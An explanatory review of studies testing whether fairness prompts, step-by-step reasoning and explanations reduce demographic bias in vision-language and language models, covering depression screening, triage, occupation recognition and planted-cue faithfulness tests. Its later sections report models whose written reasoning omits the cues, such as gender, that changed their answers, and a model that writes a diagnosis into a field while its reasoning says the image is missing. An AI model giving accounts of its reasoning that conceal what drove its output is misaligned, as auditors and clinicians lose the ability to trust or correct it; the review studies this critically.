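The paper's table shows that fairness prompting barely changed Qwen2-VL's results on E-DAIC, although the abstract says it achieved "perfect equal opportunity" while severely reducing accuracy. The gap was already zero with the ordinary prompt, because the model flagged 54 of 56 people, including every depressed person of either gender. The new prompt made it flag one more person. Accuracy was poor with both prompts and differed by a single case.

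At the start, Phi-3.5 on E-DAIC was the only combination that clearly distinguished depressed people from others. With the new prompt, the model flagged about twice as many people as depressed. It detected 14 of the 17 depressed people instead of 10, but also flagged 15 of the 39 others instead of 4. Its accuracy with the new prompt was 0.679, slightly below the 0.696 it would have scored by calling nobody depressed.

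Most of this change is a shift in the model's threshold for saying "depressed". Signal detection theory computes sensitivity and the criterion from the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR), where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$:

$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TPR}) + z(\text{FPR})\right]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, fell from 1.49 to 1.22, which is well within sampling error for 17 depressed people. The criterion, $c$, fell from 0.52 to −0.32, a large shift towards "yes". This shift could be useful in screening if finding four more depressed people is worth 11 more false alarms, but it has little to do with fairness. The published figures are consistent with nine depressed people in one gender group and eight in another, with the model finding two more in each. The gap between the groups still rose from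 0.069 to 0.097 because two people are a larger share of eight than of nine.

### Whether the explanations became fairer

ΔREF is the gap between two groups in the share of good explanations. Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022) introduced it in *Fairness and Explainability*, where they argued that a model can give two groups equal outcomes and still treat them unequally in how it reaches its decisions.

The two papers define a good explanation differently. Zhao and colleagues use *fidelity*: they remove the input feature that the explanation ranks as most important and check whether the prediction gets worse, which would show that the feature mattered. They count explanations as good in the K percent of cases with the highest fidelity. Chiang and colleagues judge whether a written explanation rests on valid evidence from the prompt, and an explanation can pass that test without having influenced the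 answer. They also don't say who or what did the grading.

In Zhao and colleagues' own experiments, ΔREF ranges from about 0.5 to 16 percentage points. Chiang and colleagues report values close to 1 for AFAR-BSFT with the ordinary prompt: 0.997 for gender and 0.960 for race with Qwen2-VL, and 0.964 and 0.940 with Phi-3.5. Under the stated definition, a value of 0.997 would mean that nearly every explanation for one gender was good and nearly every one for the other was bad. That value is also arithmetically impossible, because with 27 sessions for men and 14 for women, the largest value below 1 is 26/27, or 0.963.

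The reported numbers must therefore measure something else or contain an error, and the paper's claim that the new prompt "improved procedural consistency" depends on them. With that prompt, the numbers were almost unchanged for Qwen2-VL, at 0.985 and 0.926, but fell to 0.519 and 0.414 for Phi-3.5. If higher scores are actually better, Phi-3.5's explanations got worse. The paper reports no values for E-DAIC because the outputs lacked the structured reasoning that the grading required, even though the new prompt asked for it.

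### Penalising the features that carry gender

The study's second intervention is a fairness penalty that discourages the classifier from relying on features that correlate with gender. The classifier is trained on the frozen text encoder's output for the interview transcript, combined with voice and face measurements that small added networks encode.

To find out how much the classifier relies on a feature, the researchers used *integrated gradients*, an attribution method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$. Along the way it adds up how strongly the output $f$ responds to each feature. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula for feature $i$:

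$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions divide the whole change in the output, $f(x)-f(x')$, among the features. Suppose the output is the product of two features, $f=x_1x_2$, and the input is (2, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 6, and each feature receives 3. These attributions do not show that the two features matter only in combination, a limit that the 2017 paper acknowledges.

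The classifier's training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFA}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong predictions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the fairness penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFA}}$. The fairness penalty is high when a feature has both a large attribution and a strong correlation with gender. The paper gives no formula for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFA}}$.

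With $\lambda$ at 0.1 and at 0.5, the classifiers for both VLMs labeled everyone as non-depressed. The equal opportunity gap was zero because they detected no depressed people in either group, and the accuracy was 0.696, the share of people who were not depressed. Chiang and colleagues say this made the models useless.

The penalty probably caused the collapse. A classifier that gives everyone the same output does not respond to any feature, so its attributions and the penalty are all zero. Cross-entropy should discourage this, but only to the extent that the classifier has found useful patterns in its inputs. Even without the penalty, the classifiers using all three inputs had accuracies of only 0.607 and 0.625, and two others, one using only faces and one only voices, already gave everyone the same answer. A smaller $\lambda$ might have avoided the collapse, but the study tried only these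 two values.

The penalty also differs from the one that inspired it. Zhao and colleagues do not penalise individual features. Their algorithm brings the two groups' internal representations $\mathbf{h}$ closer together, comparing people $i$ and $j$ from different groups who have the same true label $y$. It does this twice, once with all features present and once after masking the most important ones (marked $m$):

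$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)}\left[D(\mathbf{h}_i^{y},\mathbf{h}_j^{y}) + D(\mathbf{h}_i^{m,y},\mathbf{h}_j^{m,y})\right]$$

$D$ is a distance measure. The first term targets unequal predictions, and the second unequal explanations. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) repeats the conclusion that the two goals reinforce each other, so pursuing fairer explanations also makes outcomes fairer.

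Zhao and colleagues' results only partly support this. They compared their algorithm with an ordinary small network on four datasets of tabular records. On data about reoffending, the algorithm reduced the equal opportunity gap from 3.2 to 1.1 percentage points and ΔREF from 4.5 to 2.0, and accuracy rose. On German credit data, it cut the equal opportunity gap from 31.4 to 4.6 points, but ΔREF rose from 4.5 to 10.0 and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.61. Its accuracy was 70.0% and its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.81. About 70% of the applicants in that dataset are good credit risks, so approving everyone would give an accuracy of about 70% and an F1 score of 0.82. The fairness gain may therefore be a milder form of the collapse that Chiang and colleagues saw.

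### How the researchers read their results

Chiang and colleagues conclude that clearer reasoning does not guarantee fairer outcomes. They suggest that requiring Qwen2-VL to ground its explanations made it rely more on biased internal associations with particular measurements. But the experiment did not examine the model's internals, and a change in how readily it outputs "depressed" would also explain the numbers. They describe the disappearance of Phi-3.5's racial gap as "fairness through failure", and they caution that results from 11 people are indicative at best.

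Their recommendations are sounder than some of their interpretations. They advise developers to check several demographic attributes at once, to report kappa alongside every fairness measure, and to reject any intervention that improves fairness while prediction collapses. They advise clinicians to check a model's stated reasons against the data in the prompt instead of accepting them as a justification, and to make the final decision on any diagnosis themselves.

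### Testing the rules and the reasoning separately

The study doesn't show which part of the new prompt had which effect, because it never tested the fairness rules or the request to reason alone. It also stated each person's gender and then told the model to ignore it, but never tried leaving gender out.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, ran these missing comparisons on language models that received descriptions of emergency patients and assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 to 5. The researchers made 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They measured the *flip rate*, the percentage of pairs in which the two versions received different levels.

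| Model | Ordinary prompt | Reasoning only | Fairness rules only | Name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7 | 11.6 | 11.7 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0 | 57.5 | 11.3 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7 | 46.9 | 34.3 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9 | 46.9 | 38.1 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8 | 63.9 | 48.9 | 63.5 |

Asking for reasoning worsened results the most. All five models agreed less with the urgency levels that hospital staff had assigned, and four of them had much higher flip rates. Gemini's flip rate stayed the same only because it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category.

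Fairness rules alone had mixed effects. For Gemini, the ratio of flips against the female version (rating it as less urgent) to flips against the male version fell from 1.34 to 1.10, with no loss of agreement with staff. For DeepSeek, which had the strongest bias against women, the ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. For Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano, the flip rate roughly tripled or quadrupled, which Young and Matthews interpret as greater sensitivity to gender.

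The last column casts doubt on that interpretation. Once name, age and gender are removed, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical, so any remaining flips must come from the model answering the same prompt differently. Young and Matthews measured this instability directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%. The blinded results suggest it is about 12% for DeepSeek and 14% for Mistral, as high as their flip rates with the ordinary prompt. The fairness rules may therefore have made some models less consistent without making them more biased. The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias, since random flips should hurt men and women equally. For DeepSeek, removing the demographic details brought the ratio from 2.15 to 1.00, which the fairness rules had not done.

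Other studies of language models also find that the effect of fairness rules depends on the model and the setting. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance given to people in India, added one sentence asking for a fair and unbiased response. The added sentence usually reduced demographic differences but increased them for some models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that anti-bias instructions reduced bias to near zero in simple hiring prompts, but the bias returned when the prompts included a company's name, location and culture. Asking for reasoning then removed the bias, but it came back when the prompt also told the model to be highly selective.

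A model may also be unable to work out what it would have said without the information it is supposed to ignore. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender and compared each answer with the model's answer to a version that mentioned neither. They measured answers by the log-odds of "yes" over "no". A shift of 1.34 on this scale raises a probability from 50% to 79%.

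With no fairness instruction, mentioning race and gender shifted the answers by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. Telling the models to ignore race and gender raised the average shift to 2.49 and 4.64, and asking what they would have decided without knowing either raised it to 5.46 and 9.24. The instructions reduced the average differences between groups, though not to zero, so a study that measured only those differences would have recorded an improvement. Both models also became more likely to answer "yes" when told to ignore race and gender. Some of the shift may come from the added wording, since the comparison answers came from prompts without it.

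Christian and Mazor then let the models send a question to a fresh copy of themselves that had not seen the person's details. The copy cannot react to details it never saw, so this works better than telling the model to ignore them, provided the model removes them properly from the question. Qwen2.5-7B often left gendered pronouns in.

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that when a demographic label is left out, other features can stand in for it, as a home address can for ethnicity. In the depression study, the voice measurements include pitch, from which a model could often guess gender. A run without the gender line would still have shown how much of the gap came from stating gender, even though Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5 could still have inferred it.

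## Does reasoning about the image first make answers fairer?

The models in the depression and triage studies reasoned from text. A developer can also ask a VLM to check a picture for relevant evidence before it answers, in the hope that it will rely less on stereotypes. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Fairness in Large Vision-Language Models Across Diverse Demographic Attributes and Prompts*, tried this with photographs of people in different occupations. The gap between men and women shrank in seven of the nine models. However, the right answer to every question was "yes", so a model could close the gap by saying yes more often.

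### Breaking the question into smaller ones

The photographs come from FACET, a dataset in which human annotators labelled each person's occupation and apparent gender, age and skin tone. Wu and colleagues used 5,481 images, each showing one person in one of 13 occupations. They asked each model whether the image contained, for example, a nurse, and let it answer yes, no or unknown.

The method has two stages. First, GPT-4o breaks the question into sub-questions, which the tested model answers while looking at the image. GPT-4o is prompted to assume it knows nothing about the picture, so the sub-questions depend only on the occupation. For "skateboarder", they included whether a skateboard was visible and whether anyone was standing on one. Second, the tested model receives the image and the original question again, along with its answers to the sub-questions, and gives a rationale and a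 final answer. The prompts contain no fairness rules or mention of gender.

One example in the paper's appendix is a photograph of a person on a trapeze. When asked whether the image showed a gymnast, GPT-4o first answered "unknown", because the activity could be gymnastics or acrobatics. The sub-questions were about gymnastic equipment, clothing and poses. GPT-4o counted the trapeze as equipment, said the clothing looked typical and described the pose as acrobatic. It then changed its answer to "yes", which Wu and colleagues mark as correct.

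The first answer was reasonable, since a trapeze artist may not be a gymnast. The sub-questions were only about signs that the person was a gymnast, not about a circus. The final prompt also told the model to choose the "relatively correct option", which discourages "unknown". Both features could make a model answer yes more often without making it better at recognising gymnasts.

### Results for nine models

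The table shows recall (the true positive rate) and the equal opportunity gap between men and women. Recall here is the share of people whose occupation the model confirmed.

| Model | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.806 | 0.873 | 0.697 | 0.801 | 0.109 | 0.072 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.826 | 0.841 | 0.775 | 0.795 | 0.051 | 0.046 |
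| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.897 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.822 | 0.955 | 0.741 | 0.936 | 0.081 | 0.019 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 0.839 | 0.922 | 0.807 | 0.895 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 0.918 | 0.871 | 0.899 | 0.837 | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| ShareGPT4V 13B | 0.777 | 0.849 | 0.709 | 0.843 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| MiniCPM-V 8B | 0.856 | 0.893 | 0.833 | 0.859 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Llama-3.2-V 11B | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.826 | 0.872 | 0.074 | 0.041 |

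All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may respond differently. With 3,821 men and 1,660 women, the test is large enough to show that the gap narrowed for GPT-4o, LLaVA-1.5 13B, ShareGPT4V 13B and Llama-3.2-V. The changes in the other five models, including the two increases in the gap, are small enough to be chance. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the gap shrank through levelling down, as recall fell more for men than for women.

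GPT-4o wrote the sub-questions for every model, so small models may have benefited from GPT-4o's knowledge of what to look for, and their own reasoning may have contributed little. Wu and colleagues did not test the new final prompt without the sub-questions, so their results do not show which part of the method mattered.

### Every question had the same right answer

Wu and colleagues asked about each image's actual occupation, according to the paper's list of prompts. The response counts confirm this. If every correct answer is "yes", the number of yes answers should equal the number of correct answers implied by the recall figures. The two numbers match in five of the six cases for which the paper gives counts (three models, before and after the sub-questions). They differ by 58 for LLaVA-1.5 7B before the sub-questions.

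A program that always answered "yes" would therefore have perfect recall for both men and women, with no gap between them. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to ask some questions whose answer was no, such as whether a photograph of a nurse shows a doctor.

The paper reports F1 scores only for the runs without sub-questions, and the precision used to calculate them (the share of positive answers that are right) does not measure false alarms either. GPT-4o's F1 scores imply a precision of 0.73 for men and 0.27 for women, which are just the shares of its "yes" answers that concern each group. The calculation apparently counts a correct "yes" about a man as a false positive for women.

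The counts below show how the answers changed. Since every person did have the occupation in question, every "no" is an error.

| Model | Sub-questions | Yes | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Without | 4,443 | 240 | 798 |
| | With | 4,535 | 623 | 323 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Without | 5,164 | 311 | 6 |
| | With | 4,972 | 508 | 1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | Without | 4,547 | 103 | 831 |
| | With | 5,009 | 427 | 45 |

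Gemini changed 326 of its 798 "unknown" answers and 51 of its 240 "no" answers to "yes". Wu and colleagues say that the sub-questions gave models like Gemini more detailed information and made their answers more accurate. But Gemini also changed 252 "unknown" answers to "no" and 285 correct "yes" answers to other answers. Overall, its "yes" answers rose by only 92, while its "no" answers rose from 240 to 623. LLaVA-1.6 34B gained more "yes" answers, changing 503 of 831 "unknown" answers and 44 of 103 "no" answers to "yes", but its "no" answers also quadrupled. For both models, the clearest effect was fewer "unknown" answers.

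For some models, the gender gap shrank about as much as it would have if the method had changed the same share of missed cases to "yes" for men and women. GPT-4o originally missed 19.5% of men and 30.3% of women. Changing 34% of those answers to "yes" at random, regardless of the image, would have raised recall to 0.872 for men and 0.800 for women, a gap of 0.072. The actual results were almost identical, and women remained about 1.56 times as likely as men to be missed. The same calculation reproduces the results for Gemini and comes close for LLaVA-1.5 13B.

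This does not prove that the models ignored the evidence in the images. For ShareGPT4V 13B, the method removed 46% of the errors on women and 32% of those on men, and Llama-3.2-V also improved more for women. These two results are better evidence of a change that specifically helped women, though they lack a check on false alarms.

### What the yes/no question leaves out

Wu and colleagues also asked the models to choose each person's occupation from a list of 52, where a tendency to answer yes doesn't help. The gender gap reversed, with eight of the nine models recognising women slightly more often than men and the ninth showing almost no difference. Recall was 12 to 23 percentage points higher for people with light skin than for people with dark skin, compared with a gap of at most about 4 points in the yes/no task. The list task would have been a harder and more informative test of the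 sub-questions, but the paper reports their effect only for the yes/no task and only by gender.

A single figure for all 13 occupations can also hide gaps in opposite directions. Before the sub-questions, LLaVA-1.5 13B confirmed male craftspeople 23 points more often than female ones, but female nurses 33 points more often than male ones. These biases partly cancel in the overall gap of 8 points. The paper gives no results by occupation after the sub-questions, so the gaps for craftspeople and nurses could have stayed large while the overall gap fell to 2 points.

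### When the reasons come after the answer

Two other studies of VLMs found that asking for reasons had little effect, but in both the model gave its answer first. A generative model writes its output in order, so reasons that come after an answer cannot change it, although the request for reasons in the prompt might still affect the answer.

Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models (Student Abstract)*, showed five VLMs 420 cropped face photographs, 30 for each of 14 combinations of race and gender. The models had to choose one of 32 occupations for each face and could not abstain. Since a face doesn't show what someone does for a living, the researchers compared guesses across groups instead of measuring accuracy.

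The models tended to label women "homemaker" or "social worker" and men "criminal" or "business owner", whether or not they were asked for reasons. Asking for reasons lowered the highest counts for three of these four labels and raised the one for "social worker". The total count for "criminal" across the five models fell from 8 to 5. With numbers this small, the change could easily be due to chance. The required output format put the label before the reasoning.

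Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, used a more controlled set of images. They edited the faces in 48 photographs of people in six occupations, creating ten versions of each photograph that covered five racial groups and two genders. The clothing, pose and background stayed the same, so differences in a model's answers should mostly come from the face. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong bias when it had to choose which of two versions of a photograph showed the higher earner. In 79% of the pairings between demographic groups, it chose the same group more than 90% of the time.

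In a separate task, a model saw one image and chose a letter to estimate the person's salary bracket or education level. Chen and colleagues repeated this task but also asked for a short rationale on the line after the letter. The new answer matched the old one in 86% of cases for salary and 82% for education. The distribution of answers barely changed, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.003 for salary and 0.005 for education (0 means identical distributions).

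The researchers reasonably concluded that they could leave rationales out of their main test, but they did not report whether the differences between groups changed. About one in seven salary answers changed, and such changes can alter the gap between groups without altering the overall distribution. For example, if ten men moved down a bracket and ten women moved up to take their places, the totals would stay the same but the gap between men and women would shrink.

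### Models trained to reason

Researchers have studied the effect of reasoning on bias more thoroughly in text-only language models. Many use BBQ, a set of questions about two people from different social groups. Each question has an ambiguous version, where the text doesn't contain enough information to answer and "unknown" is correct, and a version where the text gives the answer.

In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) compared three models trained to reason at length against ordinary models of the same family and size. They asked all the models to reason before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

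| Models | Ambiguous, ordinary | Ambiguous, reasoning | Clear, ordinary | Clear, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 92.9 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama 8B | 80.0 | 78.9 | 87.7 | 90.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.7 | 91.7 | 89.7 | 95.4 |

The reasoning models did better when the text contained an answer and worse when it did not. On ambiguous questions, they also gave more stereotypical answers relative to anti-stereotypical ones. This fits how the sub-questions changed the VLMs' answers. If reasoning makes a model less likely to answer "unknown", it will look helpful in a test where a definite answer is always right and harmful where "unknown" is right. But the paired models also differ in training, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

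Luo and colleagues examined wrong answers to see how the reasoning failed. In one example, a model first said that the answer was unknown, then added assumptions about age and technology until it reached a stereotypical answer. Three annotators checked 300 examples and found that 85% used a stereotype as the main justification and 74% included irrelevant or invented information. Prompting the model to check its reasoning for these two faults reduced bias. Skipping the reasoning did not help, and lowered average accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. That may be partly because these models are trained to reason before they answer.

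In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) ran the same three models with and without reasoning, so that differences in training would not affect the comparison. The models made predictions from records about income, reoffending and credit, and the researchers checked whether a prediction changed when they altered only a demographic detail. Reasoning removed some of these changes but created new ones, which the models made with nearly complete confidence. An average gap could hide this, because fairer decisions for some people could offset less fair ones for others.

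The effect also differs between models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning weakened associations between social groups and traits in some model families but left associations between non-social words unchanged. This suggests that the models were applying what they had learned in training about socially acceptable answers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning did not reliably reduce gender bias, either in the models' answers or in how they represented gender internally.

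Results from text may not carry over to images. *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026) turned ambiguous BBQ questions into generated pictures of two people and tested 23 VLMs on both versions. Every model answered "unknown" less often with the pictures than with the text, by 29 percentage points on average. The models could usually identify the demographic traits in the pictures, so failure to recognize those traits does not explain the drop. When the models chose a person, about three-quarters of their choices matched the stereotype. The answer options also changed, from descriptions of the people to "left" and "right", which may account for some of the difference.

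Of the VLMs that Khazaie and colleagues tested on questions about faces, only GPT-5.2 was labelled as a reasoning model. It had the lowest rate of biased free-text answers, at 1.8%. On multiple-choice questions, it gave the expected answer (often "cannot tell") 77% of the time, compared with 94% for Ovis2.5, a much smaller model. The researchers did not test GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off, so these figures don't measure the effect of its reasoning.

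### Combining several lines of reasoning

A single chain of reasoning can drift towards a stereotype, so another approach is to sample several chains and correct the biased ones. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this with Causal Front Door Prompting in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, but they have tested it only on text.

The method borrows an idea from causal inference called front-door adjustment. Suppose hidden social associations, learned in training, distort the link between a question $q$ and an answer $A$. If the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning $c$, and the hidden associations do not affect the reasoning directly, one can estimate the undistorted effect:

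$$P(A\mid do(q))=\sum_{c}P(c\mid q)\sum_{q'}P(A\mid c,q')\,P(q')$$

The notation $do(q)$ means setting the question from outside. The first factor is how often the question leads to each line of reasoning. The inner sum is how often that reasoning leads to answer $A$, averaged over other questions $q'$.

In practice, the method takes four steps:

1. Ask the model the question $M$ times and collect its reasoning.
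2. Sort the samples into $K$ clusters of similar reasoning. The $k$th cluster, $C_k$, gets a weight equal to its share of the samples.
3. For each cluster, find worked examples with similar faulty reasoning, each paired with a corrected version. Add them to the prompt and ask the question $T$ more times.
4. Average the new answers $a_{k,t}$ using the clusters' weights, and choose the answer with the highest total:

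$$\hat{P}(A)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{|C_k|}{M}\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[a_{k,t}=A]\right)$$

One of the paper's examples asks whether a retiree or a high-school student is a risk-taker, without giving any evidence. Of the first ten answers, six chose the student, three said the question could not be answered and one chose the retiree, so a simple vote gives the stereotypical answer. The three clusters had weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If the corrected examples led the model to say "can't answer" 90%, 60% and 50% of the time in these clusters (invented rates), the weighted total for that answer would be 0.36 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.71, making it the final answer.

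Any improvement has to come from the new prompts with their corrected examples, because the weighting does not remove bias by itself. If the answers within each cluster stayed the same, the weighted average would reproduce the original vote, with 60% for the student. The causal argument is also weak, because the same training gave the model its social associations and shaped the reasoning it writes. If the model's answer depends on something it leaves out of its reasoning, the other assumption fails too.

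The measured results are nevertheless strong. The table shows accuracy and bias on BBQ questions about age. The bias score covers the ambiguous questions, and a score of 0 is neutral while 1 is fully stereotypical.

| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini, accuracy | GPT-4o-mini, bias | Qwen-3-32B, accuracy | Qwen-3-32B, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 65.5% | 0.28 | 83.0% | 0.33 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 52.0% | 0.71 | 95.5% | 0.02 |
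| Majority vote over several chains | 50.5% | 0.74 | 99.0% | 0.00 |
| Causal Front Door Prompting | 99.0% | 0.00 | 99.5% | 0.00 |

In this test, at least, whether ordinary reasoning reduced bias depended on the model. The same request to reason nearly eliminated Qwen's bias but made GPT-4o-mini much more biased. A majority vote did not help GPT-4o-mini, because most of its reasoning led to the stereotype.

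The comparison favours the new method because the method's worked examples come from BBQ, the same benchmark as the test questions. Many BBQ questions are similar because they are generated from templates, so an example may closely resemble the question it is meant to help with. As the paper describes them, the other prompts included no worked examples. A fairer comparison would add the same corrected examples to an ordinary prompt.

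The method needs no access to a model's weights, so it could work with closed models. Even at small settings, with 10 initial samples, three clusters and five new answers per cluster, it takes 25 model calls per question. To use it with a VLM, a developer would also need worked examples with images, including photographs where the right answer is that the picture doesn't show enough to tell.

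## Do explanations show the bias that needs correcting?

An explanation can guide a correction only if it reveals that a demographic cue affected the output, locates that cue (for example, in a word of the prompt or a part of the image), and changes when the cue's influence changes. The last condition lets a developer tell whether the correction worked. If a model merely stops mentioning gender in its reasoning, the explanation looks better but the disparity remains.

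Researchers can test these assumptions by changing an input and checking whether the explanation reflects the change. Written reasoning usually fails this test when the change is to a demographic cue. Attribution does better in some text models, but mostly where researchers could also measure the bias directly.

### Biases planted in questions and images

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, planted irrelevant cues in questions for 12 VLMs. Each of 100 questions asked which of two objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Each question had two versions, one with a cue pointing to the right answer and one with the same cue pointing to the wrong answer. The difference in accuracy between the versions measures how strongly the cue affects the model.

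The text cues were a hint that named an answer, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The image cues were a hint written on the picture, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. In some runs, the prompt also contained 25 worked examples in which the cue always pointed to the right answer.

When a model got the helpful version right and the misleading version wrong, GPT-4.1 classified the model's reasoning by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned the cue but dismissed it, or never mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues count the reasoning as faithful only if it openly relied on the cue.

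Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, cited the cues far more often than the other models, which almost never did. But even the reinforcement-learning models cited image cues less often than text cues, and hardly ever cited the thickness of a box or the position of an object. This is discouraging for work on demographic bias in VLMs, because a person's apparent gender or race is usually a visual cue that the prompt doesn't mention.

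The team also found what they call *inconsistent* reasoning, where the reasoning supports one answer but the model abruptly gives the other. In one example, a refrigerator is described as smaller and more distant than a door, but the conclusion is that the refrigerator is closer. Such contradictions were more common when the cue pointed to the wrong answer, so a developer could treat them as a possible sign of a bias that is not stated in the reasoning. However, they were less common with image cues, and a contradiction does not show which cue caused it.

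### Gender and hair colour

Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested cues that models had picked up in training. One task was to decide whether a celebrity had blond hair. Blond hair is more common among the women in the dataset, so gender is a misleading cue for blond men and for women with other hair colours. The other was to tell water birds from land birds, with some birds shown against the wrong background. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent.

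| Model | Hair: accuracy when gender helps | Hair: accuracy when gender misleads | Reasoning cites gender | Birds: accuracy when background helps | Birds: accuracy when background misleads | Reasoning cites background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 87 | 0 | 97 | 90 | 70 |
| o4-mini | 93 | 86 | 0 | 96 | 85 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92 | 82 | 0 | 98 | 75 | 88 |
| Llama-3.2-V 11B | 94 | 88 | 0 | 97 | 49 | 41 |

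None of the 12 models cited gender more than 1% of the time. Gender seems to have changed few answers, but that can explain only part of this low rate. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, gender and background had similar effects on accuracy (5 and 7 percentage points), yet its reasoning cited background 70% of the time and never cited gender.

The researchers hypothesize that models cite a cue when relying on it would seem reasonable. A model would then be more likely to mention a bird's surroundings when identifying its species than a person's gender when calling their hair blond. If they are right, written reasoning will be least informative about the cues that matter most for fairness.

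A weakness of the hair experiment is that it compares photographs of different people. If blond men in the dataset have darker hair than blond women, or less reliable labels, even a model that ignored gender would do worse on the men. Comparing each photograph with a copy in which only the apparent gender was edited would rule out these explanations.

### Diagnoses without an image

*Hearsay* removed the image so only the prompt could influence the diagnosis. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a picture of a mole. Each version either gave one of 12 combinations of the patient's age, sex and race or left these details out. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every version 100 times.

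Claude always declined to diagnose a patient from a missing chest X-ray when it had no demographic details. When told the patient was a 32-year-old Black man, it diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 43 of 100 responses, compared with 13 for a Black woman of the same age. It declined for all other groups. GPT-5.4 diagnosed some patients in every group. It named sarcoidosis in 77 of 100 responses for young Black patients of either sex, while its most common diagnosis for young white men was a collapsed lung. Gemini almost always declined.

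One of Claude's responses described the sarcoidosis as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern". This explanation reveals a demographic cue, but it also refers to a pattern in an image that did not exist. No other response quoted in the paper gives demographics as a reason, and the paper does not count how many others did so.

In other cases, the reasoning did not match the diagnosis. When a 65-year-old white man asked about a skin mole, Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. In 62 of these, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that the image was missing but still entered a disease in the diagnosis field. An auditor who read only the reasoning would count these responses as refusals, while hospital software that read the diagnosis field would record a possible cancer.

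The effect also depended on a single word in the prompt. With "skin lesion" instead of "skin mole", Claude declined all 100 times, whereas GPT-5.4's diagnoses hardly changed. An audit that used only one wording could therefore miss the problem.

The study cannot show whether the models relied on stereotypes or on real differences in disease rates, such as the higher rates of melanoma in older white men and of sarcoidosis in Black Americans. In either case, a diagnosis based on a nonexistent image is an error.

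A model's answer may not depend on the image even when it receives one. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 2,548 yes/no questions about chest X-rays. Four of the systems used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite label. A convincing description of an X-ray is therefore weak evidence that the X-ray determined the answer.

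### Reasons that point to the wrong factor

An explanation can also consist of a harmless feature. Desai and colleagues asked VLMs to guess occupations from faces and found that one model's stated reason for labeling a man an engineer and a woman a homemaker was "smiling", which cannot explain why the labels differ. The models' reasons also often included turbans, hijabs and some ethnic groups, but rarely included comparable features of other groups. Searching the explanations for demographic words would therefore reveal bias more easily for some groups than for others.

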